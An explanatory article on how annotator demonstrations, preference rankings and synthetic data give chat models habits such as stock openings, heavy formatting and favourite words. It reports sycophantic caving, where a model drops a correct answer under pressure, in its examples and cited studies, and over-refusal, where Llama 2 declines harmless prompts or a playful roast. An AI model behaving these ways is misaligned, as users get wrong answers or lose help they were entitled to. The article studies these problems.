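# How annotators' demonstrations and rankings give chat models their stylistic habits

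## How a text predictor becomes a chat assistant

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Each of these well-known products runs on a large language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chat models also have habits that no question calls for. They favor certain words, break short answers into bulleted lists, open with praise, remark that they are only an AI, repeat the same joke, and agree with users who are wrong. These habits arise in training rather than from code written line by line. Developers first train a text predictor, then turn it into an assistant, mostly by using example replies and judgements about replies. Much of the chat model's manner comes from those examples and judgements.

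The text predictor, or base model, is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training is all later training.

### What a base model does with a question

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that came next in the document gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and predicts again.

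A base model can acquire a great deal of knowledge by learning to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned how to multiply. But pretraining does not specifically train the model to answer questions. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer, nine more questions or an advertisement, and a base model continues with whatever is likely.

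Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares real outputs from two models for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model, correctly starts with George W. Bush, but it has no habit of stopping after an answer, so it continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, gives Bush's name and years in office in two sentences and then stops.

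Developers can get a rough assistant from a base model without further training by placing the request in a document in which an assistant speaks. Marks and colleagues describe an early version of this method, which put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model is likely to continue such a transcript with another helpful reply. Post-training makes that behaviour the default, so the sample conversations are no longer needed.

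### What goes into each later stage, and what comes out

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that later developers have adapted. Working at OpenAI with GPT-3 as their base model, they objected that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To train the model toward the second goal, they hired 40 contractors. Such workers are usually called annotators, and developers pay them to write example replies or to judge which of several replies is better.

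The annotators first wrote demonstrations, which are the replies a good assistant would give to a set of prompts. They made up some of the prompts themselves, and others came from OpenAI's customers. Labelling guidelines (written instructions on what counts as good) told them how to write the replies. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, then trained the base model to reproduce the demonstrations word by word, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This stage used about 13,000 prompts and produced a model that answers prompts.

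Lambert stresses that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works token by token. This matters a lot for style because the objective does not distinguish the words that carry an answer from the words around them. If most demonstrations open with a pleasantry, the model learns the pleasantry along with the facts.

In the next stage, the SFT model writes several replies to the same prompt, and an annotator ranks them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues collected these preference rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and any reply to it, and returns a number estimating how much the annotators would have liked that reply.

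Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's scores to train the SFT model further. The SFT model writes replies to a new set of 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each reply, and the training procedure shifts the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. People take no part in this loop because the reward model has already been trained to predict their judgements. The result is the finished assistant. Annotators preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

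Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences they trained on belong to a specific group, mostly their annotators and their own researchers. If that group slightly favours warm or long replies, the reward model can learn to score warmth or length as part of quality, and optimising the chat model for those scores can amplify the preference.

RLHF is expensive and hard to get right, so many developers use a simpler method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the model on preference rankings without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, using the model from before DPO as the reference point. Lambert describes DPO as solving the same problem as RLHF "with fewer moving parts". Newer recipes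 often add a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training with SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

Much of the training material no longer comes from people. The SFT stage of the Olmo 3 recipe has 2.1 million examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse it. That is too many for forty contractors to write, so developers use synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written or ranked in place of a person. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. In 125,000 of them, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred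 reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected reply, on the assumption that the large model's text would be better. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose from the replies of 23 models. Annotators' preferences still influence this data, but indirectly, through models that other companies had already trained.

Synthetic data can also reinforce a model's habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces repeated goblin metaphors in the company's models to a reward for playful style. Some of the rewarded replies contained goblins, and a later search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many more examples with the word. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which a model's own replies are reused as demonstrations, strengthening the habit.

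### Style artifacts

A style artifact is a feature of replies whose frequency depends on post-training rather than on what the question requires. The kinds below recur across chat models, and the examples are invented.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Favourite words | A description of a town's bus timetable calls it a "rich tapestry" |
| Formatting | A yes-or-no question about a train ticket gets two headings and six bullet points |
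| Stock openings and closings | "What a great question!" comes before the sum of 12 and 9, and "Let me know if you'd like to explore this further!" after it |
| Canned self-description | "As an AI, I don't have personal tastes", to someone who asked which of two films is shorter |
| Jokes | Every request about lunch brings a pun on "byte" |
| Reflexive agreement | A user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model, which had correctly named Canberra, apologises and switches to Sydney |

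A canned self-description is a statement about what the model is or lacks, repeated almost word for word across many conversations. Reflexive agreement, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, is part of what researchers call sycophancy. Blank and colleagues distinguish it from flattery, such as praising a question.

Suppose that someone types "Can I freeze cooked rice?" A base model might continue: "How long does it keep in the fridge? Posted in Kitchen Basics, 14 replies. I made far too much on Sunday and hate throwing food away." That is a believable piece of a web page and no help at all. A chat model might reply as follows, with bold type added here to mark the words that answer the question:

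> Great question! **Yes, you can freeze cooked rice.** As an AI I don't get to enjoy leftovers myself, but rice is a true kitchen hero! **Cool it quickly, pack it in small portions and freeze it the same day.** Reheat it until it is steaming hot. Your future self will thank you! Would you like some recipe ideas?

The praise, the remark about being an AI, the "kitchen hero", the joke and the closing offer would fit a question about bread or soup just as well. The sentence on reheating is harder to classify as answer or habit. The user did not ask for it, but badly handled rice can make people ill, so a careful cook would probably mention it. The classification depends on a judgement about what the question needs, so two readers will sometimes disagree.

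Some evidence suggests that post-training heavily affects stylistic words. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared the next-token predictions of base models with those of their chat versions and found that the top choices matched at most positions. The differences were mainly in discourse markers, transitional words and safety disclaimers, and they mattered most early in a reply. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", are enough to push a base model into the narrow range of continuations typical of a chat model.

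Lambert rejects outright the view that post-training changes only a model's style, and points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and raise its scores on a range of reasoning tests. Style and ability change in the same training runs, which is one reason people confuse them.

A stylistic habit is not in itself an error, and every sentence of the rice reply could be true. Some habits are useful or pleasant in the right place. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" "could be harmless, even charming", and headings help in a long comparison of mortgages. In Lambert's example of a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation, the warmth plausibly does some good. Style artifacts are a problem because they appear so often, whether or not they help. Reflexive agreement is an exception, because it can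 replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Why the source of a habit needs proof

Calling a habit a style artifact is a claim about its cause. A reply's wording is not enough to show whether the claim is true, because the same habit can come from pretraining text or from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

Some of a chat model's habits may come from pretraining. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". Marks and colleagues' explanation is that the model, when playing the assistant, still speaks like the humans who wrote its pretraining text. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models already refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Post-training may still have contributed to the base models' refusals, because web text since late 2022 can include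 ChatGPT's replies, and a base model trained on them may have absorbed the effects of another company's post-training. The assistant's helpful, slightly therapeutic tone may also come partly from pretraining. Anthropic's *assistant axis* research found that base models already associate the internal pattern behind the assistant character with therapists, consultants and coaches.

Post-training can also weaken a habit. In a small test, *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays by the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten topics. The base version produced 28 pieces of markdown (the plain-text code for headings, bold type and lists), and the chat version produced 5. A test of one small model on ten topics is too limited to generalize from, but it shows that heavy formatting can appear without post-training.

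System prompts also make it harder to tell which habits come from training. In its published system prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to write reports and explanations in prose and to use lists only where they are needed, so a shortage of bullet points in Claude's answers may be weak evidence about its training. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading such prompts as lists of what a model used to do before someone told it to stop. On that reading, the prompt can hide a habit that remains in the model's parameters.

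Researchers can trace a habit to its source directly by measuring it at each checkpoint, the copy of a model saved after each training stage. Outsiders can do this only when developers release the checkpoints. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this for reflexive agreement and related forms of sycophancy, using three tests on three open models. After SFT, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons. Blank and colleagues found a different pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, where the share of correct answers the model abandoned under pressure rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

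Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. In the most similar test, Yang and colleagues gave Olmo 3 up to four escalating rebuttals with justifications and citations, and it already gave way about 60% of the time after SFT. Blank and colleagues used short challenges such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", which left more room for a later stage to make the model give way more often.

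The two teams agree that the official DPO stage slightly lowered the rate at which Tülu 3 8B gave way. Blank and colleagues then repeated that stage with the same prompts but new replies, using Qwen3-32B for the preferred ones and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. The rate more than doubled from its level after SFT, so whether DPO added the habit depended on which models had written the replies.

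## What annotators are told, and how their demonstrations become habits

The people and models that write example replies usually work from instructions. For early chat models, the writers were often paid contractors, and some developers have published part of the instructions they gave them. These published guidelines contain few set phrases. They mostly list qualities a reply should have, such as clarity or caution, and the annotator has to find words that show them.

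### What developers told their annotators

Ouyang and colleagues found the contractors for InstructGPT, their assistant version of GPT-3, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To apply, candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked replies and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the written replies, looking for roughly 75% agreement and a grade of 6 out of 7. The contractors who wrote the demonstrations therefore already judged replies much as the researchers did.

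The instructions changed during the project, and the longest published excerpt comes from the final evaluation, when annotators judged the outputs of trained models. Replies were supposed to be helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful reply would use clear language, answer the question the user meant to ask, and avoid rambling or repeating the question. In borderline cases, annotators were told to choose the reply they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task". The rating form also had separate boxes for replies that were inappropriate for a customer assistant, expressed an opinion, or made a moral judgement. The courteous, slightly impersonal manner of many chat models fits this standard well, but we can't tell from evaluation instructions what the annotators had in mind when they wrote the demonstrations.

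Ouyang and colleagues told annotators producing the training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation they reversed the order for most tasks, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". They had not used that order in training because it would have meant deciding when the model should refuse, and they worried that the model would start refusing innocent requests. So for the training data, an annotator could write a helpful reply to a dubious request, and another annotator could mark down the same reply in the evaluation.

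Annotators who compared the same replies agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Disagreement on about a quarter of comparisons leaves plenty of room for individual taste, but individual tastes partly cancel out across forty people, while shared tastes do not. If nearly every annotator likes a courteous opening, that preference shows up in the figures as reliable agreement. Shared dialect could work in the same way, and is one proposed explanation for chat models' frequent use of "delve".

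The InstructGPT demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Yet the finished model sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. That habit probably comes more from the later training on rankings than from imitating the demonstrations.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's instructions to the annotators for its open chat models. Replies had to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and harmlessness came first whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic reply. For risky prompts, the reply should first address any immediate safety concern, then explain the risks to the user, and then give further information if possible.

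This is closer to an outline for a text than to a list of virtues, and the resulting replies follow a recognizable pattern. In one published demonstration, a user asks for a brutal, sweary roast of themselves. The reply apologizes, declines, says that deliberately hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable, and suggests constructive feedback instead, even though only the user's own feelings were at stake.

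Meta also selected annotators who shared its team's judgement. Candidates sat four tests, one of which required them to grade and rank replies and match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Reviewers then checked the annotations and could correct a demonstration's grammar or improve its structure and style before approving it. Each step plausibly raised the quality of the data, but it also made the replies more alike.

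Volunteers can follow guidelines of the same kind. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an open dataset with more than 13,500 contributors. The organizers wanted the assistant's replies to be "polite, helpful, concise, friendly, and safety-aware" and to explain the weaknesses of automated assistants, which could affect how models describe themselves. Volunteers could rate any message for humour, creativity and politeness on five-point scales. After training models on the conversations, the organizers saw "a high degree of consistency" between the models' replies and the guidelines, though their account of the guidelines gives no figure for it. A small number of very active volunteers wrote a significant part of the dataset, so some of the models' manner may have come from their own habits.

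*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset built at Nvidia and shows how much work it takes to get annotators to agree. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for helpfulness began at 0.465. The team then clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, kept only the three ratings that agreed best for each reply, and removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. Kappa rose to 0.706, and a last round of filtering brought it to 0.791.

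Nvidia and its vendor excluded about half of the annotations, so some of the improvement came from deleting disagreement and some from clearer rules. Much of the deleted work was probably careless, but the same filter would also remove the work of a careful annotator with unusual taste, such as someone who always marks down a cheerful opening.

### How a rule turns into a phrase

Suppose a guideline includes this invented rule: "Show that you have understood the user's situation before you answer." An annotator with forty prompts to finish that day might write these three demonstrations.

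| What the user asks | What the annotator writes |
|---|---|
| Whether a sourdough starter that smells of nail varnish is dead | "I completely understand how frustrating that can be! Your starter is probably just hungry. Feed it twice a day and the smell should fade." |
| Whether a landlord can keep a deposit because the carpet is worn | "I completely understand how frustrating that can be! Landlords often can't charge for ordinary wear, so ask for an itemized list of deductions and check your local rules." |
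| How a fixed-rate mortgage differs from a variable-rate one | "I completely understand how confusing that can be! A fixed rate stays the same for an agreed period, while a variable rate can go up or down." |

The sentence suits the tenant, is slightly excessive for the baker, and is out of place in the third reply, because the person asking about mortgages gave no sign of confusion beyond asking. An annotator can reuse the stock sentence without the thought needed to write an acknowledgement that fits each person. A reviewer who checks only whether the reply acknowledges the user's situation would pass all three.

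The words "frustrating" and "completely understand" don't appear in the rule. But the three replies open with nearly the same sentence and then give different advice, so the opening is the most regular part of the training data. The mortgage example also teaches the model to use that sentence when replying to people who are not upset.

It is hard to tell how often real annotators take this shortcut. When Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their annotators, some of the 19 respondents found the work repetitive, while others thought it varied enough. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two replies to the same prompt one after the other, partly to discourage "slipshod" ratings. People tend to reach for ready-made sentences when their work is repetitive or they are being careless, but neither project counted how often its annotators reused one.

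A stock opening can also be deliberate. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote 200 of the demonstrations themselves. They aimed for a uniform tone, and many of their replies acknowledge the question before answering it. The model they trained did the same. When a parent wrote that her clever six-year-old found the other children at school boring, the reply began, "That's great that your daughter is so smart!" The researchers used this format because it generally improved the model's performance in preliminary experiments. They suspected that acknowledging the question helped the model work toward an answer.

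Llama 2's training shows in more detail how a rule produces a phrase. For some risky prompts, Touvron and colleagues used a technique called context distillation, in which they placed a written instruction before the prompt, let the model reply, and then trained the model on that reply with the instruction removed. The instruction for prompts about false information was to refute the misinformation, then give evidence against it, then encourage the user to ask for or look at further information.

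In an example from Touvron and colleagues, the prompt asked for a silly guide to persuading someone that the moon landing was faked. The model declined and recommended fact-checking and credible sources, but gave no evidence about the moon landing. It ended with "If you have any other questions or concerns, please feel free to ask". In effect, the second step had shrunk to general advice about evidence, and the third to a polite closing.

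The three-step instruction probably did not create that closing. With a general instruction to be harmless and positive, the model also ended its reply to the same prompt by asking whether it could help with something else. The example does show how little a reply needs to contain to appear to follow a rule. Touvron and colleagues noticed a related problem, in which distilled replies fell back on generic concerns because the model gave the instruction too much weight. They kept a distilled reply only if their safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

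Certain words in a request can also trigger a stock reply. Llama 2's chat models sometimes refused harmless requests that contained words such as "bomb". To test for this, Meta's researchers collected 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, including a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. As they added more safety data in training, the models mistakenly refused more of both these and ordinary prompts, although the rate on ordinary prompts was still only about 0.05% with all of the safety data.

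### What the model learns from a repeated opening

Supervised fine-tuning works by lowering a number called the loss. For a prompt x and a demonstration made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss L is

> L = −∑ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here p is the probability the model currently gives the annotator's next token, given the prompt and the annotator's earlier tokens. If p is 1, the token adds nothing to the loss. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.01 adds 4.61. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all the demonstrations. Touvron and colleagues set the loss to zero on the prompt's tokens, so their model learned to reproduce the annotators' words and not the users'.

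In the invented example, the model must predict both "hungry" and "frustrating". It needs some knowledge of sourdough to predict "hungry", but it can predict "frustrating" just by learning that replies in this dataset tend to begin that way. After enough examples, the stock sentence adds almost nothing to the loss.

Real demonstrations vary more than this. Suppose that 40% of them open with "Great question!", 30% with "Happy to help!" and 30% with "Sure!", and that nothing in the prompts predicts which opening comes next. If the model gives these openings the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its average loss on the opening is

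> −(0.4 log p₁ + 0.3 log p₂ + 0.3 log p₃)

The average loss is smallest, about 1.09, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A model that gave the most common phrase a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each would have a higher loss, about 1.47. In this simple case, then, SFT teaches the model to use "Great question!" about 40% of the time.

The reply also depends on decoding, the procedure that picks tokens according to the model's probabilities. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always picks the likeliest token. If "Great question!" has a 40% probability and the next likeliest opening has 30%, every reply begins with "Great question!", and the openings that annotators used in the other 60% of demonstrations never appear.

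Most other procedures draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, often after adjusting a setting called temperature. At a temperature of T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the more likely options. If the program treats each of the three openings as a single choice, the most likely opening's share grows as follows.

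| Temperature | Replies that open with "Great question!" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% |

So a mild temperature such as 0.7 barely changes the habit, while a very low one makes it nearly universal. Zhou and colleagues sampled from LIMA at 0.7 with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability, in their case 90%. Nucleus sampling keeps all three openings possible here, but it can eliminate one that annotators used only occasionally.

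A model does not always produce the most common phrase in its training data, because it generates text one token at a time. Suppose the two less common openings were "That's a good point" and "That's an interesting one". Their shared first word, "That's", would have a probability of 60%, so greedy decoding would never produce "Great question!"

Training in practice can also move the model's probabilities away from the frequencies in the data. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 passes. The model's loss on held-out demonstrations was already getting worse after the first pass, but they continued because the reward model's scores and the annotators' preference ratings kept improving. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that LIMA's replies improved while its predictions of unseen forum answers got worse. Such a model may be overconfident about particular wordings, so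 a habit could appear more often in its replies than in the demonstrations, even without greedy decoding. Neither team tested this for stock phrases.

### How few examples it takes

Zhou and colleagues set out to show that a small number of demonstrations is enough to turn a base model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and replies, with no preference training. Most of the replies came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a forum for short fiction, and the researchers wrote or adapted the rest.

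They also edited the collected material to sound like an assistant. They discarded Stack Exchange answers that were very short or very long, that used "I" or "my", or that mentioned other answers. They changed the usual opening of the wikiHow articles from "This article" to "The following answer".

Human judges rated LIMA's replies to 300 test prompts as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google Bard's 58% of the time, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. Those April 2023 products are now far out of date, but the effect of small changes to the training set is still informative. The first version of LIMA was trained only on single exchanges, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns when researchers tested it in longer conversations. After they added 30 conversations to the training data and retrained it, it failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share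 of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. In tests with a smaller model, increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no clear difference to quality.

If 30 conversations can do this much, a few annotators could in principle set the style of a whole model, though this depends on the size of the dataset. Thirty conversations were 3% of LIMA's training examples but would be only 0.0015% of a dataset with two million.

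*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* compared a chat model's replies, written by greedy decoding, with the base model's predictions. At every position, it gave the base model the same prompt and the reply so far, then checked where the chat model's next token ranked in the base model's predictions. Over 1,000 examples, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The paper counted tokens outside the top three, fewer than 8%, as shifted. These included "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember", as well as words such as "Here" that often introduce a list. In one reply, the base model could supply the factual answer, "Chihuahua", once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

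The same researchers then tried to reproduce a chat model's style without further training. They gave base models a system prompt and three fixed examples, whose answers affirmed the user's question, listed detailed points, and closed with an engaging summary that included safety disclaimers. On the researchers' own benchmark, base models prompted this way matched or beat the official chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. The prompt and examples were enough to bring out most of the familiar chat style, presumably because the base models had already learned it during pretraining.

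### Whether post-training changes only the style

Zhou and colleagues made a more ambitious claim, which they named the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with users. Both studies support this hypothesis, but less strongly than they first appear to.

The token comparison can understate how much a chat model's behavior has changed, because the base model always continues a reply that the chat model has begun. If the chat model opens with "I cannot" where the base model would have started to give instructions, the rest of the refusal may be easy for the base model to predict. The comparison would then count only one or two shifted tokens, even though the entire content of the reply has changed. "Cannot" was among the frequently shifted words.

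LIMA was evaluated mainly by asking people which replies they preferred, and a well-presented reply can win such a comparison without showing more knowledge. The model also had weaknesses that better formatting would not obviously fix. Only 6 of its 10 replies to prompts with malicious intent were safe, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that it was less robust than commercial products.

InstructGPT had already provided some evidence that post-training changes a model's abilities. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, GPT-3 made things up in 41% of replies and InstructGPT in 21%. RLHF also lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage. Format might explain part of these changes,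 since a chatty answer can lose marks on a test that expects a short extract, but it is a less plausible explanation for the drop in invented information.

The stronger challenge comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which spread after 2023. Lambert cites this method in objecting to the idea that post-training affects only style. LIMA used only SFT, and the token comparison covered chat models trained with SFT and RLHF, so neither tested this method. The superficial alignment hypothesis no longer looks tenable as a general account of post-training. The narrower finding that a small number of examples can give a model a new style does not depend on that hypothesis.

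### Models as annotators

Touvron and colleagues at Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, having found that a limited set of high-quality examples worked better than millions from other sources. When they compared 180 of the human replies with replies from the model they had trained, the model's were often just as good. They stopped collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand, because the model's safe replies were already more detailed than what the average annotator wrote. Because of these results, Meta's annotators then wrote fewer replies and mostly compared existing ones.

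HelpSteer2 divided the work in a similar way. Human annotators supplied all the ratings but only 5.9% of the replies, and the rest came from Nvidia's own models and Mixtral, an open model by the French company Mistral. So by 2024, a project with 1,000 annotators could leave nearly all the writing to models. But the dataset is for training reward models, so we can't infer from it how many demonstrations people were writing at the time.

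Anthropic went further with what it calls character training, which it introduced with Claude 3 in 2024 to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. In the company's description, quoted by Willison (2024), Claude first writes messages a person might send that are relevant to a trait, such as questions about values. It then reads the list of traits, writes several replies to each message, and ranks them by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic trains a preference model, its term for a reward model, on the results.

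An interview quoted in RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* compares this to Anthropic's earlier method of training on a model's own judgements, but "without any human data". But Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just published research on how to give AI a personality* reports that researchers constructed and adjusted the traits by hand and closely checked how each one changed Claude's behaviour. In practice, people had moved from writing replies to writing the guideline and checking its effects.

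The traits were broad. One that Anthropic published includes the words "I am interested in ethics and try to be thoughtful", and the company said that it tried to avoid giving Claude narrow views. But a broad trait leaves the wording open, just as the invented rule about understanding the user's situation did. Claude doesn't rush as a contractor with forty prompts to finish might, but all its replies draw on one model's habitual expressions, whereas forty contractors would each bring their own. When the same model also ranks the replies, it may rank highest those that display the trait most visibly. This could produce stock phrases as easily as hurried annotators do. The goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models, which spread from a reward for playful style, suggest that this can happen.

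The division of labour is easier to see in an open version of character training described in Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research. The method begins with a list of statements about a persona, each starting with words like "I am". The researchers gave the list to GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model released in 2025, and it wrote replies in character. These became the preferred replies for DPO, and a model without the list supplied the rejected ones. SFT followed. The trained model could pick up both the intended persona and whatever mannerisms GLM-4.5-Air brings to any persona.

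For most commercial models, it is hard to tell what share of demonstrations people still write. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta had reported using 10 million examples for Llama 3's fine-tuning and preference training but gave no further details. Interconnects' *Character training* describes Anthropic's process as "extremely synthetic data-heavy" and criticizes the leading labs' lack of transparency. Open recipes are easier to examine, and Olmo 3's relies on models for its preference pairs.

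More recently, the guideline itself has become training material. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic reports that training on demonstrations of good behaviour is often not enough. Training Claude to explain why some actions are better than others worked better, as did training it on fuller descriptions of its character. Combining these principles with demonstrations worked best. Claude's behaviour also improved after training on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. Neither kind of text resembled the tests, so the improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that post-training only selects a format.

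A model trained on its guideline may also repeat it. According to the RLHF Book lecture, Claude models began in late 2025 to describe a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced, and the company later confirmed that it existed. InstructGPT's annotators had to interpret the written rules, each deciding what a helpful reply sounded like. Training a model directly on the rules removes some of that interpretation. Whether it also reduces stock phrases is uncertain, because Anthropic's findings concern ethical conduct, not style. The model-written replies still mattered, since Anthropic found "consistent, surprising improvements" each time it worked on their quality.

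## How rankings enlarge a small preference for style

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to use an opening such as "Great question!" about as often as the demonstrations do. Training on preference rankings can push the opening far above that rate, even if annotators only slightly prefer replies that contain it. Part of this increase is mathematical and would occur even if the reward model had learned the annotators' preferences perfectly. The rest comes from reward models that exaggerate those preferences or get them wrong.

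### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for analysing paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a reward r, and the chance that reply A beats reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if its reward is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

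The formula can also give the reward gap from a win rate, because the gap is the logarithm of the odds of winning. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had people choose between versions of scientific abstracts, and they chose the version with more of the words that chat models overuse 52.4% of the time. The odds are 0.524 / 0.476, or about 1.10, so the reward gap is log 1.10, or about 0.096. Such a weak preference would be hard to notice by reading the rankings, since the other version still wins 476 times in 1,000.

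### From rewards to a new model

RLHF does not simply push the reward as high as possible, because the model could then drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score well. The training objective includes a penalty for leaving the starting model, which is usually the SFT model:

> average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities of replies differ from the old ones. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and a small β lets the model move further. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution that maximises this objective:

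> new probability = old probability × exp(r / β) / Z

For each prompt, Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when we compare two replies to the same prompt, so training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β).

Suppose the favoured style has a reward advantage of 0.096 and β is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds that a reply has the style by exp(0.096/0.05), or about 6.8. If 10% of the starting model's replies have the style, the odds rise from 1:9 to 6.8:9, and the share rises to about 43%. With β at 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 2.6 and the share reaches about 23%. The table gives the results for other values.

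| β | The odds rise by a factor of | A style in 1% of replies reaches | A style in 10% reaches | A style in 50% reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 11% | 52.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 23% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% | 43% | 87% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With β at 1, a style that starts in half of the replies ends up in 52.4% of them, the same rate at which annotators chose it. Smaller values of β raise the annotators' odds of choosing the style, here 1.10, to the power 1/β, much as a low decoding temperature makes the most likely opening even more likely. At a β of 0.05, the odds become 1.10^20, or about 6.7 to 1.

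Researchers do use values this small. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, set β to 0.04 for most of their experiments on reply length. But values from different projects can't be compared directly, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and developers sometimes rescale their rewards.

The table assumes that the reward model has learned the gap of 0.096 exactly, that replies with and without the style are otherwise equal, and that training reaches its optimum. In practice, a reward model may learn a larger or smaller gap, a reply with a list may also contain better advice, and training usually stops short of the optimum. So 43% illustrates how strong the effect can be and is not a forecast for any real model.

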